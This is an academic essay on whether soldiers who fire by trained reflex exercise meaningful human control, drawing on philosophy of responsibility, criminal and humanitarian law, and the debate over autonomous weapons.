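Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft, adapted guidance control to people who act through complex machines. They proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that a person knows something only if her belief would change with the facts. If a commander relies on a method to find out whether children are near a target, the method should give the right answer whether or not they are there. The weapon must also behave as the moral reasons require.

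A system can get the right results without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but when someone examined how it worked, they found that it had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

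The tracing condition requires at least one person who helped design the system, or who uses it, to be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that people may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

Neither condition refers to deliberation when force is used. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control doesn't require a person to be close to the effects in space or time. But they agree with Horowitz and Scharre that a person who presses a button whenever a light goes on is not in control. Tracking helps to explain why, because that person would press the button whatever the weapon was about to hit.

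### Two soldiers

The two conditions come from a theory about individuals, so they can also apply to a soldier and her rifle. Imagine two members of the patrol, Mills and Ortega. Mills has trained in exercises that include people surrendering, civilians and members of her own side. Ortega has trained on a range where every figure is hostile. When the ambush begins, each turns, fires within a second and hits a gunman who is shooting at the patrol. Neither deliberates, and both shots are lawful.

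The first step is to identify what produced each shot, which in both cases was a trained response to a cue. The second is to keep that response the same, change one feature of the scene at a time, and ask what each soldier would have done. Each change must come early enough for a person to see it and stop.

| What is different | Reason to hold fire | Mills | Ortega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Fires | Fires |
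| The gunman has dropped his rifle and raised his hands | He is surrendering | Stops | Fires |
| A child has stepped in front of him | She is a civilian | Stops | Fires |
| The figure is wearing the patrol's own uniform | He is a friend | Stops | Fires |

Mills's response tracks the reasons that matter, while Ortega's works like the program that detected snow. Ortega has learned to shoot when a figure appears, which gave the right result in the ambush only because the figure happened to be a gunman.

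The last step is to look for someone who understands the response and is answerable for it. Mills probably qualifies. She has stopped in some exercises and failed to stop in others, so she has a fair idea of what she will do, and she knows that people may blame her if she shoots the wrong person. Ortega may believe that he would stop for raised hands. His instructors may know that he would not, but even if they accept responsibility for his training, he still fails the tracking condition.

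Mills can therefore be in control of her shot even though she did not deliberate about it. Ortega controlled where the bullet went, and he meant to hit the man, but he lacked control in an important respect. He did not control whether to fire, because no good reason to hold back would have stopped him.

Something that never happened can affect who was in control. Ortega's case is like that of a driver whose brakes have failed. The driver is not in full control of her car, even if the road is empty and she reaches home without needing them.

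The comparison is a simplification, partly because no soldier stops every time, as the stopping experiments show. Someone therefore has to decide how reliable a response must be to count as tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that their account needs such a threshold and expect it to vary with the purpose.

The result also depends on whose reasons the response should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that they may be a designer's or a commander's. They imagine a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon because it suits her goals, and conclude that she is in control of it and fully to blame. If Ortega's army had deliberately trained him to take no prisoners, his shots would track his commanders' reasons and could be under their control. He fails the test only if the relevant people wanted surrendering fighters to live.

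A defender of (A) could object that the table leaves out a reason. Heyns wanted someone to consider each case individually before a person dies, and Mills did not consider the gunman as an individual. If the need for individual consideration is itself a relevant reason, no fast response can track it. But this requirement concerns the respect owed to the gunman. Mills could have fired at the right people for the right reasons and still failed to meet it, which suggests that the requirement is separate from control.

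### Can responsibility go back to an earlier choice?

If Ortega later shoots a man who has his hands up, he may still be to blame for something he did earlier. Philosophers call this tracing, and their usual example is a drunk driver. He is too drunk to control the car when he hits someone, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition grew out of this idea, but it also covers people other than the one who finally acts.

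Manuel Vargas, another philosopher, wrote that nearly everyone in debates about free will appeals to tracing "with equal enthusiasm". In 2005 he argued that it often fails, because people cannot foresee what their earlier choices will lead to. In one of his examples, a teenager named Jeff decides to become more of a jerk because jerks seem to be popular with girls. Decades later, as a manager, he has to lay off some employees, and he does it cruelly because cruelty now comes naturally to him. Most people would blame him, but as a teenager he could hardly have foreseen that he would one day humiliate these employees in this office.

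Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that Jeff only had to be able to foresee that he would treat some people badly if he became a jerk, not the details of how. They also pointed out that tracing is sometimes unnecessary. If the adult Jeff can still see that his employees are upset, and could respond to that, he is responsible for what he does now, whatever he chose at fifteen.

Another reply is to give up tracing. On this view, the drunk driver is responsible for taking a terrible risk by drinking and driving, whether or not he hits anyone. The philosopher Matt King has defended an approach of this kind.

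Ortega's case is harder than Jeff's. A nineteen-year-old who enlists can foresee that he may kill people, and perhaps that he may kill someone by mistake. He probably can't foresee that hundreds of hours of training with hostile targets will leave him unable to stop when someone raises their hands. If foreseeing "I may kill someone wrongly" is enough, then nearly every soldier is responsible for nearly every mistake. By the same reasoning, anyone who learns to drive and later runs someone over is responsible for it.

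The people who designed his training could foresee much more. They chose the targets, and they can read the experiments on mistaken shots. Responsibility could therefore lie with them, or with a commander who sent Ortega into a town without checking what he had practised. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that airline pilots should check before take-off that their aircraft will let them do what they may later have to do.

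Responsibility can also be split so that nobody meets both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will use it wisely, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could easily happen with infantry, if instructors know that their range training never rewards holding fire and commanders assume that a qualified soldier can tell whom to shoot.

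Even when tracing establishes responsibility, it doesn't show that the person controlled the act. The drunk driver is responsible for the crash because he gave up control of the car. If someone else is answerable for Ortega's shots, there is good reason to blame them and to change his training, but it doesn't follow that Ortega could have stopped.

### Whose response is it?

Mills meets the tracking condition, but through a response the army trained into her. Fischer and Ravizza think people do not own a process that someone else instilled in them by brainwashing or indoctrination. If military training is like that, her shot might be more the army's act than her own.

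A soldier doesn't lack control over a response just because other people instilled it, since other people instilled most of what anyone can do. As Zahavi explains, McDowell thinks people acquire a mind by learning a language, which hands down a tradition about what counts as a reason for what. McDowell adds that this tradition includes a standing obligation to reflect critically on it. This suggests that a better test is whether the soldier can examine what she has learned and reject it if she finds it wrong.

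Mills may well pass. If she volunteered, she knew roughly what the training was for, and she can see what it has done to her. A conscript had less choice about the training, but he too may come to accept the response as his own. Two writers on military training reach different conclusions about how far it allows soldiers to do this.

In *Military Leaders' Obligation to Justify Killing in War to their Soldiers* (2002), Kilner, a US Army major who taught philosophy at West Point, supports training soldiers to shoot by reflex. He admits that such training works by "bypassing their moral autonomy", since soldiers learn to kill without deciding to, but he thinks it is permissible because it helps them win and survive. He objects that armies don't explain to soldiers why the killing is justified. Soldiers will think about it eventually, and he wants their leaders to show them that they would have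 chosen the same act if they had been able to reflect.

The explanation he offers rests on self-defence. Killing someone is justified, according to Kilner, if four conditions hold:

- The attacker is morally responsible for the threat.
- The threat is to something worth killing for, namely life or liberty.
- The threat is imminent.
- There is no other reasonable way to avoid it.

Kilner thinks enemy soldiers in war normally meet these conditions, including conscripts, who at some level chose to serve. Many philosophers would dispute that. But a man with his hands raised plainly doesn't pose an imminent threat, and Kilner says that leaders must train soldiers to kill only when it is justified. His argument therefore supports Mills's training over Ortega's.

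Some officers worry that soldiers who think about morality will hesitate. Kilner expects the opposite, because soldiers who are sure they are right will act faster. He compares them to religious crusaders, but people who are certain of their cause may also be slower to notice a reason to stop. His better argument is that soldiers need some practice in moral judgement if they will have to decide for themselves when to fire. Before the US invasion of Panama in 1989, a battalion commander told his troops that they would have no time to ask permission to fire and that their consciences would have to guide them.

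Soldiers have a much stronger claim to own their trained responses if they learn why they may kill and can question what they learn. They have then deliberated in advance about the kind of act they will later perform within a second. A lesson meant only to reassure them adds little, because they would acquire the justification the same way they acquired their reflexes, without questioning it.

The philosopher Regina Surber argued in 2023 that modern armies condition soldiers not to reflect on whether their killing is wrong. Recruits live apart from civilians, learn to say "engage a target" when they mean "kill a person", and fire at man-shaped figures until they do it automatically. They also learn to think of themselves as members of a group. Surber thinks that without such conditioning, there would be no professional soldiers who could kill repeatedly in war.

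Surber criticises Jeff McMahan and others who hold that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause do wrong when they kill, even if they follow the laws of war. On that view, soldiers have a duty to consider whether their war is just. Surber replies that armies train soldiers not to ask this, so most of them cannot recognise that they have the duty. She also denies that training merely excuses them, because if every soldier were excused, the duty would not guide anyone's conduct.

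Part of her evidence is weak, because the supposed rise in firing rates from the Second World War to Vietnam goes back to Marshall's doubtful figures. She also leaves neuroscientists to determine whether conditioning reduces a person's capacity for moral thought, and an army may discourage reflection without preventing it.

Robert Underwood, an army officer who fought in western Baghdad in 2005, is one soldier who did reflect. In *Moral Reasoning and Action in War* (2019), he writes that soldiers go to great lengths to kill some people and not others, and so "often take themselves to be fighting according to reasons". He argues that moral reasons should figure in their deliberation about whom to kill. His experience makes it hard to believe that training always ends moral thought, though an officer with an Oxford doctorate is hardly a typical soldier, and Surber says that the higher ranks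 have far more freedom to choose.

Surber is mainly concerned with reflection on whether a war is just. A soldier who has stopped asking that can still notice that a man is surrendering. Surber mentions that soldiers also learn the law of war and must disobey unlawful orders, and she compares their detachment to that of surgeons, who couldn't cut people open without it. A surgeon who has learned not to be horrified still controls her scalpel. If Surber is right, Mills may still track the reasons in front of her, but she may not have had a fair chance to accept or reject being someone who kills on cue.

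### Guilt after killing

Kilner thinks that soldiers who kill by reflex often suffer for it later. He quotes a man who fought in Somalia in 1993 and had no moral qualms at the time. Years later, the man was most upset by "how easy it was to pull the trigger over and over again". Kilner also describes a first sergeant in the 1991 Gulf War who heard movement in a bunker, shouted for the people inside to come out, and fired three shots when nobody answered, killing two Iraqis. The sergeant seemed untroubled then, but later twice tried to kill himself.

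Kilner originally said such men had post-traumatic stress disorder. In a later essay, *Integrity, Disobedience, and Integrating my Professional Identity*, he writes that he would now call their condition moral injury, the harm people suffer when they witness or take part in something that violates their deepest moral beliefs.

People can suffer moral injury even if they have done nothing wrong. Chapa, in *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure*, cites Sheila Frankfurt's study of combat veterans, in which 102 people identified an act that had violated their beliefs. Of these, 32 named killing an enemy combatant. The figure does not show how many soldiers who kill suffer moral injury as a result, because it leaves out everyone who reported no such act. It also doesn't distinguish those who fired automatically, as trained, from those who had time to think.

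One of Chapa's own cases suggests that deliberation is little protection against distress. In 2015 the crew of an American Reaper drone followed a senior terrorist in Afghanistan who was walking with a boy, apparently his son. They waited until the man was alone and killed him. The boy then came back and began to put the pieces of the man's body together. The pilot, who had a son of about the same age, said he couldn't watch and asked someone else to take the controls. The strike was lawful, and he'd had plenty of time to consider it.

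Kilner may still be right that moral education helps. Chapa also wants it, but he would rather teach soldiers that a justified killing is still terrible than assure them that they did right. Neither offers an experiment to test whether such teaching helps. Researchers would need to compare soldiers who had received it with similar soldiers who had not, and find out how much time each had before firing.

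Guilt is also poor evidence either way about whether a person controlled an act, because people feel guilty even about things they could not control, such as hitting a child who ran into the road. The man from Somalia seems to regard the shots as his own, yet he is disturbed by how little he had to do with them. His distress is still a good reason for an army to care about what its training does to people.

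### If claim (B) were false

Someone who finds Surber persuasive might conclude that no conditioned soldier owns her shots, and so that (B) is false. How armies should respond would depend on why it was false. If soldiers' responses failed to track reasons, armies could add surrenders and civilians to their exercises. If soldiers did not own their responses, adding these would not help, but moral teaching that they were free to question might. If control required deliberation at the time of the act, no training for close ambushes would be enough.

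Even if soldiers who respond without deliberating lacked control, commanders who knew this would be answerable for sending them out, much as a drunk driver is answerable for setting off. Campaigners could still demand control over new weapons, just as regulators demand more of new cars than of old ones, but they could no longer claim that ordinary soldiers already have such control.

Mills's case suggests that (B) is true of at least some soldiers. She fired without deliberating, as (C) says some soldiers do, and she was in control, so (A) is false. Ortega's case shows that (B) needs a stricter reading of "well-trained". He could pass both the Army's 2008 qualification test, which rewards only shooting, and the earlier exercise with coloured shapes. If passing those tests makes a soldier well-trained, some well-trained soldiers do not control whether they fire. (B) is plausible only for soldiers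 who have also shown, in realistic exercises, that they will usually stop when there is a good reason to.

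## What does the law require of the person who fires?

A criminal court could hold both Mills and Ortega responsible for their shots, although only Mills would have stopped for a child. Criminal law excuses involuntary movements, but whether a person deliberated rarely matters. International humanitarian law is more demanding because some of its duties require somebody to think before anyone fires.

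### Reflexes, habits and voluntary acts

In common-law countries, a person is normally guilty of a crime only if he did something voluntarily. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a model statute from 1962 that many US states have borrowed from, sets out this requirement in section 2.01. It lists four kinds of movement that are not voluntary:

- a reflex or convulsion
- a movement during sleep or unconsciousness
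- conduct during hypnosis or resulting from hypnotic suggestion
- any other movement that is not a product of the person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual"

The words "or habitual" mean that an act done out of habit counts as voluntary. A driver who turns towards his old office out of habit and hits a cyclist has therefore acted voluntarily, unlike a soldier whose hand clenches at a bang.

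The difference is whether the person could have acted differently. Under Australia's federal code, a plea that conduct was involuntary succeeds only if the person had no capacity for choice, according to *4.2 Voluntariness*, an Attorney-General's Department guide for lawyers. The driver could have looked up and braked, but nobody can decide not to be startled. In *Bratty v Attorney General of Northern Ireland* (1961), the English judge Lord Denning similarly described an involuntary act as one "done by the muscles without any control by the mind".

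According to the encyclopedia entry *Voluntary Act*, an act chosen on impulse, without thorough deliberation, can be voluntary as long as the person was capable of restraint. Its example is a hiker who slips on a mountain trail and grabs a bystander's arm. He acted voluntarily because his mind quickly grasped what was happening. The soldier in the ambush is much more like the hiker than like a patient whose knee jerks under a doctor's hammer.

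The law can call a shot deliberate even if the person who fired didn't think it over. Guidance for judges from Queensland Courts says a person is criminally responsible for firing a gun only if this was "a deliberate choice", which here means that he meant to fire. A footballer can commit a deliberate foul in the same sense, without having thought about it first.

Ortega is a harder case than the hiker. If his training left him unable to stop for raised hands, his lawyer might argue that he had no capacity for choice. Justices Gummow and Hayne rejected a similar argument in the High Court of Australia's *Murray v The Queen* (2002). Murray had carried a loaded shotgun into his living room. He said he meant to frighten a visitor into leaving, and that the gun went off when something hit him on the head. The justices warned against looking only at the movement of his finger, since almost any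 quick act looks involuntary when described so narrowly. In their view, the act was discharging the gun, which included loading, cocking and pointing it.

Gummow and Hayne also considered a trained marksman who fires as soon as he perceives a threat, without stopping to think, and said that his act is still willed. Only these two of the five judges signed this passage. The court ordered a new trial, and most of the judges did so because the trial judge had misstated the burden of proof. But if Gummow and Hayne are right, Ortega's shot was voluntary, and a person can satisfy the voluntary-act requirement while failing the tracking condition for meaningful human control.

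### *Ryan v The Queen*

Courts can also look at what a person did before an involuntary movement. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, one voluntary act is enough for criminal liability, even if an involuntary one follows it. A man who knows he has seizures and drives anyway may be guilty of killing someone during a seizure.

The leading Australian case is *Ryan v The Queen* (1967), which the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Voluntary act of the accused* still recommends to judges as a general authority. In March 1965 Robert Ryan robbed a Sydney service station with a loaded and cocked sawn-off rifle. He kept the rifle pointed at the attendant with one hand while he tried to tie him up with the other. The attendant moved suddenly, and the rifle fired and killed him. Ryan said he had pressed the trigger by reflex and was guilty only of manslaughter. The jury convicted him of murder, and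 the High Court unanimously refused his application to appeal.

The judges gave different reasons, which the High Court of Australia reviewed in *Murray*. Chief Justice Barwick thought the jury could have found any of four things:

- Ryan fired intending to hurt the attendant.
- He fired intending only to frighten him.
- He fired in panic, with no particular aim.
- He pressed the trigger in a convulsive reflex.

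Only the convulsive reflex would make the discharge unwilled, and even then the jury could decide that the act that caused the death was pointing the gun. Justices Taylor and Owen thought the press of the trigger could not be separated from the earlier acts of loading the rifle, leaving the safety catch off and pointing it at someone who might well resist.

Justice Windeyer treated the trigger press itself as voluntary. He said that a man who aims a loaded rifle at someone with his finger on the trigger cannot call it a reflex if he fires in response to a sudden threat, because firing is a probable and foreseeable result of what he has chosen to do. Windeyer also doubted that an act is involuntary "merely because the mind worked quickly and impulsively".

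The importance of earlier conduct depends on the offence. In New South Wales at the time, murder included some killings in the course of other serious crimes, so the prosecution did not have to prove that Ryan wanted anyone to die. Queensland had no equally broad rule, and Justice Gaudron said in *Murray* that a death resulting merely from presenting a loaded gun there might be manslaughter but would not be murder. In 2017, the High Court of Australia quashed a Queensland murder conviction in *Koani v The Queen* because the jury had heard an alternative case in which the shotgun might have gone off through an unwilled act.

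The reasoning in *Ryan* resembles what philosophers call tracing, but it would rarely help to convict a soldier. Ryan had no right to point a rifle at the attendant, whereas a soldier on a lawful patrol has done nothing wrong by loading hers. If a bang startled her and she shot a child, a court could look for earlier carelessness, such as resting her finger on the trigger against orders. Without such carelessness, she would probably not be guilty of anything.

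### Intention without premeditation

An act can be intentional without being voluntary. The Attorney-General's Department mentions sleepwalkers who have attacked people purposefully, and points out that a plea of involuntariness may succeed even if the defendant clearly intended to kill. Most shootings are both voluntary and intentional, and the dispute is usually about what the person knew.

Intention also differs from premeditation. A man who grabs a knife during a quarrel and stabs his brother to kill him intends the death, though he had not thought about it a moment earlier. Many US states reserve first-degree murder for premeditated killings, so deliberation makes the crime worse there, while campaigners for human control treat it as a safeguard. These positions are compatible, because soldiers are supposed to deliberate in order to avoid acting unlawfully, and the murderer has acted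 unlawfully despite deliberating.

For war crimes, the main rule is Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Unless another rule applies, a person is guilty only if he acted with intent and knowledge:

- He intends his conduct if he means to engage in it.
- He intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".
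- He has knowledge if he is aware that a circumstance exists, or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

Article 30 does not mention premeditation or deliberation. Suppose Ortega shoots a man who has raised his hands. If Ortega saw the hands, understood that the man was surrendering and fired anyway, he could be guilty of a war crime even if all of this took less than a second. But if he fired before he was aware of the raised hands, he lacked the necessary knowledge. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses a person if it means he lacked the required state of mind.

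Fast shooting therefore makes a war crime harder to prove. The two versions of Ortega's shot would look the same to a witness, and Ortega himself might not know which was true. Training like his could cause many wrongful deaths without any soldier committing a war crime. But Article 30 governs only individual guilt, so the army may still have broken humanitarian law.

### Article 57, duty by duty

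Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol imposes several duties besides checking the target. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Article 57 applies to returning fire in the ambush because the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence".

The table shows when each duty requires thought and what that duty leaves a soldier to do at the moment of firing. The classification is an interpretation, because the treaty does not specify how anyone must think.

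| Duty | When someone has to think about it | What it requires of the person firing |
|---|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | Throughout the operation | To stay alert and be ready to stop |
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | Before the attack, for as long as circumstances allow | To look for a weapon, a uniform or signs of surrender |
| Choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm | Mostly when planning and equipping the patrol | Perhaps to fire single aimed shots |
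| Refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive | Before the attack | To notice that civilians are near, and weigh the harm if nobody else has |
| Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is unlawful | During the attack | To notice and stop |
| Warn civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | Before the attack | Usually nothing in an ambush |
| Choose the least dangerous of several equally useful targets | Mostly in planning | Usually nothing in an ambush |

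The duties to verify the target, choose the means and refrain from excessive harm fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". States have disagreed about how far down the ranks these duties extend. When Switzerland joined the Protocol, it declared that they bound only officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, but it withdrew the declaration in 2005. If a sergeant orders his squad to attack a house, he is the obvious decision-maker. In the ambush, nobody had decided to attack these gunmen until the soldier fired. The duty to verify must therefore apply to her if it applies to anyone, though looking may be all that is feasible in one second.

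The law does not specify who has the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. Britain understands the duty to bind only people who have the authority and the practical possibility to do so. A soldier with her own rifle has the practical possibility, at least until it fires, and no order could give her the authority to shoot a child. If she sees the child in time, she doesn't need to deliberate further to know that she must hold her fire. But if the attack has to stop because the expected civilian harm has become excessive, somebody may have to weigh that harm against the military advantage again.

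Because of the word "apparent", the rule might not cover a soldier who never looks. The duty of constant care helps to close this gap, as does Article 41, which protects people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that most of these rules depend on what soldiers can see. A man who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Soldiers may shoot an enemy in uniform even if he has no intention of fighting. Heller thinks soldiers can follow the law because its central rules are simple and seldom require them to work out what others intend. He allows that human judgement will sometimes be necessary, as with the children and their toy guns. His account fits the duties to look and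 stop better than the duty to weigh civilian harm, where soldiers have no visible sign to rely on.

In *Weaponising Neurotechnology* (2014), the international lawyer Gregor Noll imagines a weapon that would make even looking and stopping impossible, because a drone operator's brain signals would go straight to a computer. People can detect and classify a target in about 200 milliseconds, before they become conscious of it, so the weapon could fire before the operator was aware of a target. Noll doubts that the operator or his commander could apply humanitarian law without reviewing each decision, which would use up the time saved.

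Noll worries partly that we assume people recognise a civilian through conscious reasoning. The race between firing and stopping suggests a simpler objection to a weapon that fires on the first signal from the brain, which is that the operator has no time to cancel the response. A soldier with a rifle still has to turn, aim and press the trigger, and in that time she can see a child and stop.

### What a reasonable soldier would have known

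Courts judge whether someone met these duties by the information available at the time. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated northern Norway during his retreat because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him, and they never came in the numbers he feared. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes in 1948 but acquitted him on that charge, because he could honestly have concluded from what he knew that the destruction was necessary.

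The law sometimes requires a belief to be reasonable as well as honest. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. To assess proportionality, it asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances would have expected after making reasonable use of the information he had. Those circumstances include time, so a commander with an hour and a drone overhead may have to study a house carefully, while the soldier in the ambush has to act on what she can see at a glance.

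It is less clear whether a soldier's training is also one of the circumstances. If a court asked what a reasonable soldier with Ortega's training would have noticed, his army could lower its legal standard by training him badly. It would be fairer to compare him with a properly trained soldier who had the same view and the same amount of time. By that standard, Ortega acts unreasonably if he shoots a man whose raised hands Mills would have seen. He may still not be a war criminal, because Article 30 requires knowledge and carelessness is normally not enough. But Article 91 of the Protocol makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, so his government could owe compensation.

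Article 50 also requires soldiers who are in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. It is more sensible to ask whether a reasonable soldier who looked would have been in doubt than to read the rule literally, which would excuse soldiers who fire too fast to have any doubts. Under the more sensible reading, firing at "suspected" positions, as one drill for cadets recommends, is legally risky wherever civilians might be hiding.

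### Duties to train and supervise

Some of the Protocol's duties apply away from the fighting. Article 83 requires states to include humanitarian law in military instruction, in peacetime as well as in war. Under Article 87, commanders must make sure that soldiers know their obligations and act to prevent violations they know are coming. Article 82 requires legal advisers to be available to advise commanders on how to apply the law and how to teach it.

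An army could arguably comply with Article 83 by giving Ortega an annual lecture on surrender and then sending him back to a range where every figure is hostile. He would know the rule but be unable to follow it. None of these three articles explicitly requires practice in holding fire. Reading them together with Article 57 strengthens the case for such a requirement, because an army can hardly take constant care to spare civilians if it knowingly sends out soldiers who cannot hold their fire.

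The European Court of Human Rights came close to this reasoning in *McCann and Others v United Kingdom* (1995). In 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish armed group. The soldiers believed the three were about to detonate a car bomb by remote control, but the suspects were unarmed and had no detonator. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed this, for what they saw as good reasons, and did not fault them for acting on it. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed enough for faulty intelligence and the soldiers had learned to keep shooting until a suspect was dead. The judges wrote that this "reflex action" lacked the caution to be expected of people enforcing the law.

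*McCann* concerned a peacetime police operation, where officers must normally try to arrest suspects, so it does not set a standard for an ambush in war. The court excused those who fired on a mistaken belief and condemned the state for how it had prepared them, and that division of responsibility would still suit a case like Ortega's.

More legal advice will not necessarily make soldiers better at recognising an unlawful attack. In *Missing in Action*, Bassok (2016) argues that lawyers now approve many operations in advance and that soldiers often no longer see the battlefield with their own eyes. He thinks these changes together make soldiers more likely to carry out certain manifestly unlawful orders.

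### Does the law require discretion in each case?

The strongest legal argument for deliberation comes from administrative law, which governs how officials use public power. In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) argue that in modern warfare states exercise executive power over individuals. Many wars now pit an advanced army against an armed group in a failing state, where civilians may have no government able to protect them. Lieblich and Benvenisti think the attacker owes these civilians some of the duties that officials owe to the public, because it can decide what happens to them.

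The most important of these is the duty to exercise discretion. An official must consider each decision in light of the purpose of his power and the interests of the people affected. He may not "fetter" his discretion by deciding every case in advance. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (Lieblich, 2016), a talk to the UN's expert meeting, gives two reasons for this duty. Considering someone's case shows respect for that person, and nobody can foresee a complicated world well enough to make good decisions entirely in advance.

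Lieblich interprets "constant care" in Article 57 as a duty to exercise discretion "up to the last moment before pulling the trigger". He argues that using autonomous weapons breaches this duty, because real discretion requires the ability to examine one's own thinking, which weapons that follow a program lack. He also doubts that states would let such machines make decisions about their own citizens. A 1995 European directive had already given people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing.

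Some defenders of autonomous weapons, such as Schmitt and Thurnher in *Out of the Loop* (2013), reply that programmers and commanders have already exercised discretion. Lieblich thinks this reply merely restates the problem, since the law requires discretion in real time. He adds that a commander usually cannot predict what the weapon will do, and that if he could predict it exactly, the weapon would be too simple to comply with the law. This leaves out the possibility that a commander knows the limits of what a weapon will do without predicting each attack, much as he knows roughly what a patrol will do.

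The soldier in the ambush is a problem for Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument, because battle drills also fetter discretion by settling the response in advance. When the cue came, she did not consider the gunmen's interests or the purpose of her power to shoot. If the law requires real discretion before every shot, she broke it, and so has nearly every army that trains its infantry this way.

Orders create a similar difficulty. Bassok (2020), in *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, objects that Lieblich and Benvenisti misunderstand what an order is. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, he treats an order as a reason to stop weighing other reasons. A soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order but does not need the tests of administrative law to recognise one. Bassok thinks emotion separates soldiers from machines here, since a soldier may be horrified by an order that lawyers have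 cleared.

His objection is strongest when a soldier has received a specific order and weaker when she fires on her own initiative. Even a soldier ordered to attack a house has a duty to stop if she finds only children inside. The law also leaves room for restraint because, as Shany emphasises, it permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them.

Lieblich and Benvenisti could accommodate the soldier better by drawing on administrative law itself. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a case Lieblich cites, a company asked for government grants towards the cost of its gas cylinders. The ministry's policy was to refuse grants for items that cost less than £25 each, and the cylinders cost about £20. The company lost, and Lord Reid said that an authority with many similar cases to decide may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it will still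 listen to anyone with something new to say.

A drill can work the same way. Mills follows a standing rule to shoot back at people who ambush her patrol, but she would depart from it if she saw a child or raised hands. Ortega's discretion is fettered, because nothing new would change his response. The analogy is imperfect, since the ministry had months to read letters and could correct a mistake, while Mills has less than a second and cannot undo a death. That is a good reason to require her to be able to stop reliably, but more deliberation under fire would not necessarily give her that ability.

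Lieblich also asks for less discretion when the targets are combatants. He accepts that if soldiers may kill enemy fighters simply because of their status, targeting them requires no substantive discretion. But he believes the moral case for killing them depends at least partly on the threat they pose, so "some kernel of discretion" must remain, for example to recognise that a fighter is out of action, which Mills can do by looking.

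The whole argument is also a proposed reading of the law that few states have endorsed. Lieblich acknowledges that humanitarian law does not refer directly to administrative principles. The comparison between war and government is less convincing when two states with comparable armies fight each other, as in Ukraine, than when a powerful army controls most of what happens to a village.

Lieblich and Benvenisti therefore have to decide how strict the duty they describe is. If it requires a soldier to examine her own thinking before each shot, she will breach it in most close ambushes, however good her training. She can comply without deliberating if it requires only that she remain able to notice a reason to stop and act on it.

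## If trained soldiers need not deliberate, why should autonomous weapons need a human?

A soldier can control her shot, and obey the law, without deliberating when she fires. Defenders of autonomous weapons can reasonably ask why a machine should have to meet a higher standard. Their case, the parity argument, has four steps:

1. A soldier's trained response can be acceptable even if nobody deliberates when she fires.
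2. It is acceptable because people deliberated in advance, about her training and her rules of engagement.
3. People can also deliberate in advance about what an autonomous weapon may attack.
4. So an autonomous weapon's attack can be acceptable even if nobody deliberates when the weapon fires.

Suppose the patrol in the ambush has a small wheeled robot with a rifle. Engineers spent two years deciding what it may shoot at, and the commander decided to bring it after a morning's deliberation. When the gunmen open fire, the robot detects the muzzle flashes and shoots one of the gunmen before any soldier reacts. According to the parity argument, this shot is as acceptable as Mills's.

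Step 2 is wrong as stated. Ortega's instructors also deliberated in advance, perhaps very carefully, but he still can't stop for a man with raised hands. Mills's response is acceptable because of what the deliberation behind it produced. She fires and would stop for the right reasons, and somebody understands her response and is answerable for it.

The argument still holds after this correction. The robot would pass the same test as Mills if it also stopped for raised hands, a child or a friendly uniform, and if its commander understood it and was accountable for its actions. Anyone who accepts her shot but rejects the robot's must either find another difference between them or doubt that such a robot can be built.

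### Heller's case for certification

Heller published the fullest version of the parity argument in 2023. He first responds to the objection that machines should not decide to kill. In his view, machines only execute rules that people wrote, such as an instruction to fire if a camera image matches one in a database with a probability above 95 per cent, and so don't decide anything.

Such a rule is general, so nobody knows beforehand exactly what the weapon will hit, but Heller thinks this is nothing new. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. Infantry use "reconnaissance by fire", shooting at a place where the enemy may be hiding to see whether anyone moves or shoots back. If every attack required an intention to hit a specific target, as the ICRC's argument suggests, these practices would be unacceptable too. Some people would accept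 that conclusion about reconnaissance by fire, at least where civilians might be hiding.

Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an imaginary human who sees accurately, reasons well, sets aside fear and anger, and reliably does what she has decided to do. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased, he says, citing many experiments on shooting errors. He doubts that training can fix this. A review for the US Army found that several techniques for reducing bias work by replacing intuition with analysis, which soldiers may not have time for in a fight. A Canadian defence study concluded that the biases are too deeply rooted in human psychology for any broad remedy.

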